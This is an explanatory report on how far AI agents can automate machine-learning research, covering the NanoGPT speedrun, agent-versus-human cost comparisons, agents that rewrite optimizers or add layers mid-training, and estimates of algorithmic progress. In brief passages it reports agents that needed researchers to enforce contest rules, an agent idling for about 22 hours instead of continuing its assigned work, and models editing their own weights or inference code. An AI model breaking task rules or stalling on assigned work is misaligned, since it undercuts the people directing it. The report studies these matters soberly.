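A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 27. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, calls the optimizer track closer to research because contestants look for the best method however long each step takes. Results on this track are measured in steps, so they can't be compared with results in seconds from a timed track. An optimizer that halved the number of steps but tripled the time for each would easily win the optimizer track, but training would take 50% longer.

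### What the first 77 records were made of

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the small timed track, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, sorted these records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped with the sorting, so the labels are partly an AI system's judgement.

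A shallow change adjusts a setting or adopts somebody else's software. A moderate one takes some expertise to adapt, and a deep one is a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one. Muon counted as a breakthrough, the highest level, because other researchers adopted it widely. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21 in the speedup. Because successive speedups multiply, deep changes and breakthroughs account for only the remaining factor of about 1.5.

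The pattern is similar when the methods are grouped by source. Methods imported directly from papers or software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted methods by 3.0, and methods invented for the speedrun by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon's, used an invented method. The share rose to a third in later records, when contestants had used up most of what they could borrow.

The size of a gain is a poor measure of its depth. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the savings from each record. Lowering a limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, a change METR classed as shallow, saved 4.8%. The median saving was only 1.2% over 29 improvements, which together cut the time from 214 seconds to 132. A 2025 post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, gives rough estimates for 16 changes from that period. Ten changes to the model or its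 training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six software engineering changes saved about 9. Varying the reach of attention and the batch size (the amount of text per step) saved the most, at around four seconds each.

Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Hiverge's agent improved the gates on some connections and the way the chips share work, which saved 1.2%, the median. Two other agents, Locus and Aster, sped up kernels. The fourth, Station, raised the lowest learning rate and used shorter texts at the start of training. It also found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled program, a bug that people had missed for months.

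METR judged all four shallow or moderate, and none rested on an invention. This is weak evidence about agents, because if a third of recent records rest on inventions, there is about a 20% chance that four records picked at random would include none that do.

METR also gave four reasons for caution about contests like this. An agent may have seen the winning ideas during training. Starting from the latest record leaves it no later record to copy, but it can still borrow ideas from published papers. The public history contains only successes, so nobody can tell how many attempts failed before a person or an agent set a record. A trick that improves a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with 100 billion. And pretraining is one part of AI research, so faster progress there may not speed up the rest.

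### What a 1% gain costs

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents built on leading models could reproduce the improvements behind speedrun records that people had already set. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

A year later, METR compared agents with people on the same budget. Two frequent contributors suggested in interviews that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR started six agents from an 85.56-second record set in March 2026 and let each spend more than $10,000. For each agent, it estimated the budget at which a person would begin to do better. That budget ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

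The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, kept changes that had seemed to help only by chance, and their final code was no faster than the baseline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The estimate for human researchers implies a gain of about 1.2% at $3,000, which the better agents could match, and about 4% at $10,000, by which point they had fallen behind. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply and then slowed down, while the human estimate is based on a constant rate of improvement.

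The $2,400 covers a person's labour, whereas experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' bills. METR thought managing those experiments better would cut the cost considerably, but did not expect it to help the agents find much larger improvements. Intology, the company behind Locus, ran a similar test in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight chips and no internet. They recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

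### With and without other people's records

Prime Intellect ran two large experiments on the optimizer track, where results are measured in steps. In the first, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 worked for about two weeks and could read everything that other contestants had published. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports roughly 10,000 training runs, which used 14,000 chip-hours. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

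The agents relied heavily on human work. Claude built its best recipe around Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published. It found Contra-Muon only because the researchers restarted it and it looked at the contest's submissions again. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or get an agent to stop fixating on one method. In the first round, Claude sat idle for about 22 hours, waiting for instructions after being told to carry on alone.

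In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is the best direct evidence that agents tune well and invent badly, but the agents may instead have rejected good ideas because they tested them poorly. They often tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, which could make a good optimizer look bad. In the first round, the researchers thought the agents gave up too early on SOAP, a published optimizer that the record recipe used for some of the weights three rounds later. If agents discard good published methods this way, they presumably discard good new ones too.

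In the second experiment, the agents had no internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent received eight chips and the training script with standard settings, and was told that a better method existed. Under Prime Intellect's rules, the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry needed 2,600.

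Loss varies by chance between training runs, so an agent had to train its recipe eight times and reach an average loss of 3.27859 rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe would beat 3.28 by that margin through luck about one time in a thousand, which corresponds to a typical variation of 0.0013 per run.

The table below lists some of the per-model results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column is the share of the 690 steps between the baseline and the human record.

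| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Experiments | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 427 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 185 | 8.1% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 after 24 hours could easily be chance, since two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart by then. Its final lead is partly because it ran for three times as many days. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so these results come from good runs rather than average ones.

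The 81.7% may be slightly too low. The official contest accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, 40 fewer than Prime Intellect's stricter rule required. If the human record also needed 40 more steps under that rule, Fable 5 would have closed about 87% of the gap.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It cut the run to 2,950 steps when it had the published records, two weeks and many interventions, compared with 3,234 when it worked alone for a day. The extra time and computation explain some of the difference, but other people's ideas probably explain a good deal of it. Fable 5 then did better without the internet than either agent had done with it three months earlier.

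Most models tried the same winning ideas, but their results differed because some ran their experiments better than others. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or blamed it for a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retested rejected ideas whenever the recipe changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that the same recipe with the same random seed gives slightly different results, because the chips are not perfectly repeatable. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could compare two recipes on one seed and detect differences that would otherwise take many more runs to find.

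Deciding which negative results to distrust is part of what people mean by research judgement, and an agent that only swept through settings would not do it. But Prime Intellect was surprised that every ingredient of the winning recipes resembled something already in the literature.

### From 39.9 seconds to 6.7

The timed record had fallen to 39.9 seconds by October 2026. Herman Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds in one step, a sixfold speedup. Brunborg describes this as larger than all the improvements since 2025 combined. That is true as a ratio, since the earlier records in Brunborg's list, starting from 214 seconds, together made the run about 5.4 times faster, but those records saved far more seconds.

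Brunborg's method lets the model look up hints from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, as it predicts. A program can count which tokens tend to follow a given run in a large text, without gradient descent. After "New York", for example, "City" and "Times" would have high counts. The method probably speeds up training because the network no longer has to learn common phrases, so more of the training can go towards improving the predictions that counting gets wrong.

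N-gram counts are much older than neural language models, and the speedrun had already used a related idea in record 62, which gave the network extra learned vectors for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Brunborg added a far more effective way to use the counts. Nobody knows yet whether it will help large models, which are trained on enough text to learn the common phrases anyway.

If the agents of early 2026 mostly found savings of a percent or two, this record is a strong example of the kind of step they missed. But contestants can use AI coding tools, so a record in a person's name may not be entirely human work. Each of the four agent records also included work by a person.

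### Do agents tune while people invent?

The evidence consistently supports this claim. Agents failed when Prime Intellect required novelty, produced nothing fundamentally new in 153 later runs, and set no deep records among the first 77. People found Muon and Contra-Muon, and the sixfold speedup is credited to a person.

But human researchers seldom invent new methods either. Most of the 31-fold speedup came from borrowed or adapted methods, and dozens of people worked for almost two years to produce the new ones. Nobody gave a human researcher the novelty-only task with the same two weeks and chips, so the agents' failure rate can't be compared with a human one.

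METR and Prime Intellect also applied different standards. METR classed record 62 as deep and as an invention, although it combined a published idea from 2017 with a more recent one from DeepSeek. Prime Intellect found that its agents used only ingredients similar to existing ones, and did not count their combinations as new methods. A single judge applying one standard to both might find a smaller difference.

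Contamination can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model's originality. A model that read about an optimizer during its training may appear to discover it. A model may also work out a method that people published only after its training data ended. Anyone who compares the result with today's literature will call it familiar, even though the model invented it by any ordinary standard. Prime Intellect's models had different cut-off dates, and some of the ideas in the 2,600-step record were recent, so this could have happened in either experiment.

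Budgets are just as hard to compare. Fable 5's best run used about 1,670 chip-hours over nine days. The human record took months of work by many people, who also saw one another's results. The agent probably made much faster progress than any single contestant, but nobody knows whether it was cheaper, because nobody has counted the contestants' hours or failed runs.

The contest also suits agents because it gives them a single number to improve and a result within minutes. Much laboratory work offers neither. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) describes Mini-Frontier-Lab, a set of 29 tasks that Meta and four universities released in December 2026. The tasks range from pretraining a model to serving a finished assistant. The best agent, which used the newer Claude Fable 5.2, reached the level of a human expert in 3.4% of its attempts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*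 (Owen, 2026) also concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, based on early evidence from a separate test, InnovationEval.

The 3.4% doesn't contradict the 81.7% in the speedrun, because the two measure different things. Mini-Frontier-Lab's figure counts only attempts that reach the expert's level, while Prime Intellect gave partial credit for progress toward the human record. If Prime Intellect had counted only runs that matched the record, all 153 would have failed.

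A decisive test would give people and agents the same starting code, chips and total budget, including wages and model fees. The agents would have no internet access, and the starting code would be newer than their models' training data. Judges would rate the depth of each idea without knowing which side produced it, using only the literature available to the contestants. Both sides would have to report their failures. Muon mattered because it also worked in much larger models, so the organisers would then test the best ideas at that scale.

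Such a test could be informative without being enormous. If agents came up with new ideas as often as recent speedrunners, about one in three of their records would depend on a new idea, and there would be only a 4% chance that eight independent records included none. The main expense would be paying enough people to spend weeks on the same problem.

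## Can a network be redesigned while it is being trained?

A network can be redesigned while it is being trained, at least at small scale. In 2026, AI agents rewrote optimizers and added new layers to networks partway through training, and most of those runs ended with better results than ordinary runs. The evidence is stronger for optimizers than for layers, because the results on layers come from one company's account of its own early experiments.

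Earlier searches compared whole training runs, and even the optimizers they found, such as Lion, follow the same rule throughout a run. A laboratory that can afford only one full-length run would benefit from improvements it can make without starting again. Engineers have sometimes adjusted the learning rate by hand during a large run. Changing the network's structure is harder, because a new part must not destroy what the network has already learned, and a person or program has to work out where to add it.

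### Adding units without changing the output

A new part with random weights would disturb every calculation after it. *Net2Net* (2015) describes how to avoid this by choosing starting weights that make the enlarged network compute exactly what the original did.

Suppose a layer has two units that both receive the number 2. Their incoming weights are 1 and 3, and their activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, so they output 2 and 6. Their outgoing weights are 4 and 0.5, and the result is:

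4 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 11

To add a third unit, the program copies the second one, including its incoming weight of 3, and splits the outgoing weight of 0.5 between the two copies:

4 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 11

A network can be widened without changing its output on any input by copying some of its units. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) gives the general rule, which is to copy a unit's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by the number of copies. The copies always produce the same number, so together they contribute as much to the next layer as the original unit did.

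Perfect copies also get identical slopes, so gradient descent would move them together and the extra unit would be useless. A little random noise or an uneven split, such as 0.2 and 0.3, solves this. The uneven split still gives 11, but the two incoming weights now have different slopes.

*Net2Net* adds a layer that initially returns its input unchanged. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it fails with some other activation functions. Adding a 13th layer to GPT-2 small is easier because the model has residual connections. If the last matrix in each half of the new layer starts at zero, the layer adds nothing to the vectors passing through it, and the model's predictions stay the same. Gradient descent can't add the layer itself, because the number of layers can't change gradually, but a program can add it without raising the loss,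 and gradient descent can then change the zeros as training continues.

An engineer still can't tell from this whether a 13th layer is worth adding. Some methods determine the number of layers during training. Cirrincione (2026) describes a transformer whose structure is determined during training, without a language model, so nobody has to fix the number of heads or layers in advance. An agent that writes code could also add kinds of layer that the original designers never considered.

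### An agent that rewrites the optimizer

The update rule is easier to change during a run than the architecture, because the weights can all stay as they are. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 revise the update rule. Their system, OPAL, keeps the architecture fixed and has two programs that the agent can rewrite as training goes on. One updates the parameters at every step, and the other collects measurements the agent chooses, such as the size of the gradients in each part of the network.

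In one run, the agent found that the slopes for one component kept reversing direction, a sign that its steps were overshooting, so it halved that component's learning rate. In another, it noticed that the numbers in the vocabulary table had grown to about 15. At that size, the 16-bit format can store only values that are 0.0625 apart, so rounding would have erased more and more of each update as the learning rate fell. The agent switched the table to arithmetic that loses less to rounding.

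The most informative comparison used a 125-million-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2 small, trained on Amharic text. Lower scores are better.

| Training recipe | Bits per sentence on new text |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Best fixed recipe from a search over four learning rates | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that best recipe | 80.73 |

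The best fixed learning rate was 20 times the standard one, so the standard recipe was badly tuned for this task. OPAL got about 90% of the improvement in a single run, while the search needed four runs. Its further gain over the best fixed recipe was only 0.2%, which could be chance.

OPAL also improved the results of image-generation models. On one model, it lowered FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better), from 2.18 to 1.83, a 16% improvement. But the official recipe for that model used a version of Adam, and the agent switched most of the large matrices to Muon early in the run. An engineer could have done that before training began. On another model, whose recipe already used a variant of Muon, FID improved by 6%. Training the first model with Muon from the start would show how much of its gain came from the agent reacting to the training.

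It clearly helped that the agent could react when something went wrong. The researchers inserted four stretches of random images and labels into an image classifier's training data without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote and tuned a filter that held back batches with unusually high loss. After that, the third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth didn't lower it at all. With ordinary optimizers and standard protections, accuracy still fell by 28 to 76 points each time.

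When a tenth of the training labels were wrong, OPAL reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. Averaging the weights over time, a standard remedy, raised ordinary training to 77.5%, which reduced OPAL's advantage to about one point.

In the first image-generation run, the agent's roughly 100 decisions cost $6.42, on top of about $510 of chip time. Pausing training for each decision made the run 1.3 to 4.4 times as long, but letting training continue while the agent worked added only 1% to 14% to the time. Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once. The gains were smaller on the NanoGPT optimizer track, where the run is short and many people have already tuned the recipe. OPAL also does not yet support models split across many chips, which rules out the largest training runs.

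*RSI-Opt* (2026) describes a similar system in which an agent rewrites the update rule during a run, while an outer loop carries lessons from one run to the next. The system tries a new rule briefly and restores the old one if the new code crashes. This protects against broken code, but not against a rule that runs without errors but gradually makes the model worse.

### Editing weights leaves the structure alone

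An agent can also edit the weights directly, without using the optimizer. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit about 0.016% of the weights in a small Qwen model. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Critics mentioned in 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, replied that the model had a serious repetition problem, so the edit may have fixed that without adding any mathematical ability.

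*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own weights. In one test, the model had to repair a damaged copy of itself, and the ability appeared only in larger models.

These edits change only the values of parameters. The edited model has the same layers, matrices and number of weights as before, so its configuration file still describes it correctly. An edit to GPT-2 small could disable one of the 12 attention heads in a layer by setting that head's output weights to zero, but no edit to the existing weights could add a 13th head.

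### Layers written as code

*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that changes a network's structure during training by writing short programs and inserting them as "code layers". Gradient descent still adjusts the ordinary weights, and it also adjusts how much the network relies on each program.

In its first experiment, the agent worked on a 12-layer language model built with nanochat, a small open training program by Karpathy. 网易's *AI亲手改写Transformer架构！DeepSeek自我改造暴涨7分* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the agent inserted a layer. To find where an addition would help, the agent used a tool it had developed itself, which doubleAI calls the phantom gradient. The tool calculates which change to a given layer's output, made by a hypothetical module placed after it, would lower the loss fastest. After the agent filtered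 out ordinary noise, layers 2 and 4 stood out.

The reasoning behind such a tool can be written in one line. Let h be the vector that leaves a layer, c(h) the output of a candidate program, and g a gate that controls how much of that output the network adds:

h ← h + g · c(h)

When the gate g is zero, the network behaves as it did before. The slope of the loss with respect to g is then ∇L(h) · c(h), the sum of each slope for h times the matching number in the candidate's output. Suppose h has two numbers with slopes −2 and 1, so the loss would fall if the first number rose or the second fell. A candidate that outputs (1, −1) gives −2 − 1 = −3, so opening the gate by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.3. A candidate that outputs (1, 2) gives −2 + 2 = 0 and would not help at first.

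The agent wrote dozens of candidate programs and compared them with the phantom gradient at layer 2 on one batch of text. It then inserted the best one behind a gate set to zero. Within 100 steps, gradient descent had raised the gate to 0.58.

Fahlman and Lebiere's cascade-correlation method (1990) worked similarly. It trained a pool of candidate units to match a network's remaining error, then added the best one to the network. The agent has far more to choose from because it can write arbitrary programs. But its test still measures only the immediate effect of a small change, so a part that becomes useful only after long training could score zero.

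The agent intervened three times in a run of 1,500 steps, and the loss fell after each change. By the end, the model was about 15% ahead of ordinary training. Versions with scrambled code did no better than ordinary training, which is good evidence that the programs' logic mattered, not just the addition of extra parts. This comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary learned layer in the same place would have helped as much. If the programs slow down each step, the time saved would be less than 15%.

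One of the programs, about 20 lines long, corrects the model's predictions as it reads. By the time the model reaches a token, its predictions for earlier tokens can be checked against the text. The program finds the 64 most similar earlier mistakes and takes one step of gradient descent on the model's internal vectors, without changing the weights. doubleAI calls such layers "alien", and whether people can understand them is a separate problem. But the principle is familiar from DeltaNet, whose rule for updating its memory is also one step of gradient descent, on the squared difference between what the memory returns and what it should return.

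### When a layer arrives

doubleAI's second experiment suggests that a good part can do badly if it arrives too early. The researchers limited a model's attention to about 500 words and tested whether it could recall values assigned to variables thousands of words earlier. The agent wrote a layer that stored such values and looked them up. According to 网易, the model did 17 points better when the layer arrived partway through training than when it was there from the start.

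A possible explanation is that a lookup layer needs consistent internal vectors to search with. At the start of training those vectors are close to random, so the layer returns noise and the network may learn to ignore it. The agent had also written the layer for a partly trained network, which favors the later version. A fairer test would keep the gate closed for different lengths of time, repeat each version with several random seeds, and let the agent write a layer for the untrained network.

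If the finding holds up, every search described so far would have rejected parts that work only when added later, because those searches trained each candidate with all its parts in place from the first step. In the two-loop formula, the design a would have to specify when to add each part as well as which parts to use, which would make the search space much larger.

### From 33% to 79%

The third experiment used CLRS-Text, a collection of classical algorithms, such as sorting, written out as text. A transformer trained on problems of certain sizes solved new problems of those sizes but failed on sizes in between. For example, a model trained on lists of 8 and 16 items might fail on lists of 12. Training for twice as long did not fix this. Adding code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. NetEase reports a rise from 55% to 84% across 30 algorithms after ten code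 layers.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can find a weakness in a network and largely repair it. Showing that this is a good way to build networks would require comparing it with a stronger alternative than an unchanged transformer. doubleAI writes that its agents can produce exact programs from "a handful of failing examples". If any of those examples came from the in-between sizes, the ordinary model should get them as training data too. Examples of classical algorithms are also easy to produce, because a program can generate any number of them at every size.

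The agent had another advantage, since its language model was trained on the textbooks these algorithms come from. A network that can call an ordinary sorting program would presumably solve nearly every sorting problem, so 79% looks low by comparison. The most useful comparison would be with an engineer who had the same information and the same total budget, including the part used on the agent's rejected candidates.

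### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash works on itself

In the last experiment, the same model wrote the code and ran it. doubleAI let the 40-layer mixture-of-experts model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) examine its own internal vectors while it solved mathematics problems. According to 网易, the model learned to recognise signs in its deepest seven layers that its reasoning was about to go wrong, and wrote a program that goes back and tries again when those signs appear. Accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%.

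The experiment shows that an agent can sometimes improve the system it runs on without another training run, provided the new part works with the existing weights. It took place after training had ended and changed no weights, so it does not show a network being redesigned during training.

The contests have about 60 problems in total, so seven points is roughly four problems. If the model attempted each problem only once, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Going back also takes extra computation, and language models often do better on mathematics when they can try a problem several times. A fair baseline would therefore give the unmodified model the same computation and let it submit its most common answer. Another would send the model back equally often but at random moments. If sending it back at random gained six of the seven points, reading the internal vectors would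 have contributed only one.

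## How much of AI progress has come from better designs?

Language models have improved since 2012 mainly because developers have trained them with more computing power. Better methods have also reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Most of the gain that researchers can trace to architecture came from one change, the move from recurrent networks to the transformer, and later architectural changes have added little in small-scale tests. Agents that design networks can speed up only the part of progress that comes from design, and published estimates of how large that part is vary enormously.

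### What an eight-month halving time means

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given validation loss halves every eight months. After three years it has halved 4.5 times, so the methods are 2^4.5, or about 23, times as efficient. A laboratory using the new methods gets a result that would have required about 23 times as much computation with the old ones. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

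Physical compute has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the industry, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. Together the two factors would raise effective compute about 2,800-fold. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and on that scale methods account for 39% of the growth.

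The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years. The other letters are fitted constants. Without t, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls predictably as the model and its dataset grow. The terms with t make each parameter and each token worth a fixed percentage more every year. Training takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the halving time is ln 2 / (a + b).

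The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version by Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate of about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Over three years, methods would become about 3 times as efficient with a halving time of 22 months, and about 260,000 times as efficient with one of 2 months.

Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000 times from methods, while physical compute grew about a million times. The team did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in the data. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a better method from that of a bigger budget. The estimate also relies on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which Parker Whitfill has argued could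 badly distort the result. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Putting old parts back into new networks

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues swapped the components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer for older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

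| Newer component | Older component | Saving from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each half of a layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a version of Adam | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotated queries and keys to mark position | Position vectors built from sine waves | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, which combines Swish with a gate | GELU, an activation function without a gate | 1.17 times |
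| A simplified normalisation step | The standard step | 1.09 times |
| Recent learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 times |

These savings don't multiply. Multiplying the separate results for the activation function, normalisation, position marking and learning-rate schedule predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four reverted. When the team reverted them together, it measured a figure of 1.33. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends would give 2.7, so the exact shortfall is uncertain. An old part probably does worse in a modern network than among the parts it was designed for, which makes each replacement look more valuable than it was.

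The move to the transformer was different. The usual language model before 2017 was the LSTM, a recurrent network. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and fitted a line to each:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to reach the same loss. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The four later changes to the transformer barely affected its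 exponent, which was 0.089 without them.

Another gain that depends on scale came from balancing model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for the same increase in compute, parameters and text should each grow by about 3.2 times. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to leaving the vocabulary table out of the parameter count, since the table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

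For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated savings are:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the better balance for a factor of 3.7, and mixture-of-experts layers and all the smaller changes together for the remaining factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer makes up 72% of the total and the balance 16%. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total averages about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 times a year for an eight-month halving time.

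The figure of 352 is extrapolated a long way from small models. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the total to between 485 and 35,860. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out Muon. These figures are from a 2026 revision. Articles that quote a total above 20,000 took it from an earlier version, which extrapolated to larger training runs.

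### Progress without new ideas

Suppose the field had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then stopped inventing. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have grown as budgets grew. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that a study like Ho's would have recorded this as continuing algorithmic progress, although the algorithms had stayed the same. The measured rate of progress can depend entirely on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would show efficiency gains of about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but none against ordinary transformers, because their advantage over transformers would stay at a factor of two.

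*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that efficiency would have risen 155-fold over eight years if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. The estimate uses the earlier figures from the paper led by Gundlach, who spreads the same gain over 11 years, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months.

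The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful check because the data and the target loss stay fixed. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that the computation needed to train a model like GPT-2 small fell by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. A separate analysis by Whitfill gives a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. Both estimates predate Brunborg's 6.7-second record. If the number of operations fell as fast as the time did, the same calculation with that record included would give a factor of about 2.4 a year, so one good idea can change the estimated trend over seven years.

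### Splitting a 600-fold saving

Training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported matching it for about $73, roughly a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (low-level code) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes chose these numbers as a plausible fit rather than measuring them. They show how the architecture and the optimizer could together account for only a factor of five in a 600-fold saving.

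The evidence on data is better. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired a training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and covered the architecture, the optimizer and the training settings. With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

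Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the savings in compute overlap more than this suggests. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 44, while Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57 times a year gives a factor of only about 15 over six years.

The result also depends on the tests, which were ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code and patents, scored worse on them than models trained on the web pages used for GPT-2. Gundlach thinks better text accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4 when the amount of text is fixed. GPT-2 was probably trained on the same pages about ten times, so some of the apparent progress from better data may come from training on more text and repeating it less. Large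 models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they can absorb more poor text without harm.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, likewise credits data with most of the improvement, but sees signs that architecture and optimizers have begun to matter more, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and the spread of Muon. Patel and Han add that measuring progress by compute saved understates the value of work on models, because much of that work has made larger runs possible. For example, QK-Clip kept Kimi K2's attention scores from growing too large, but it would do little for a small model that trained smoothly without it.

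Data work may be easier to automate than architecture design. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could directly test many of the kinds of improvements to data made in the past, by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

Most of these studies leave out training after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, improved on mathematics and science benchmarks by as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have achieved. Part of that gain requires much more computation for each answer. Byrnes doubts that efficiency is the right measure for such changes. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that it is, because a small model trained this way can match a larger one that wasn't. When Ho includes both data and later training,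 his best guess for the overall rate is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Low-level code has contributed less to the speedrun than its share of the engineering might suggest. Gundlach attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to it since 2024. It may have contributed a factor of 2.25 between 2019 and 2024, but that figure is very rough because prices and training details are uncertain. The possible gains are also limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Laboratories keep working on low-level code because each new chip and each larger cluster creates new inefficiencies.

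### Gains that a small test would miss

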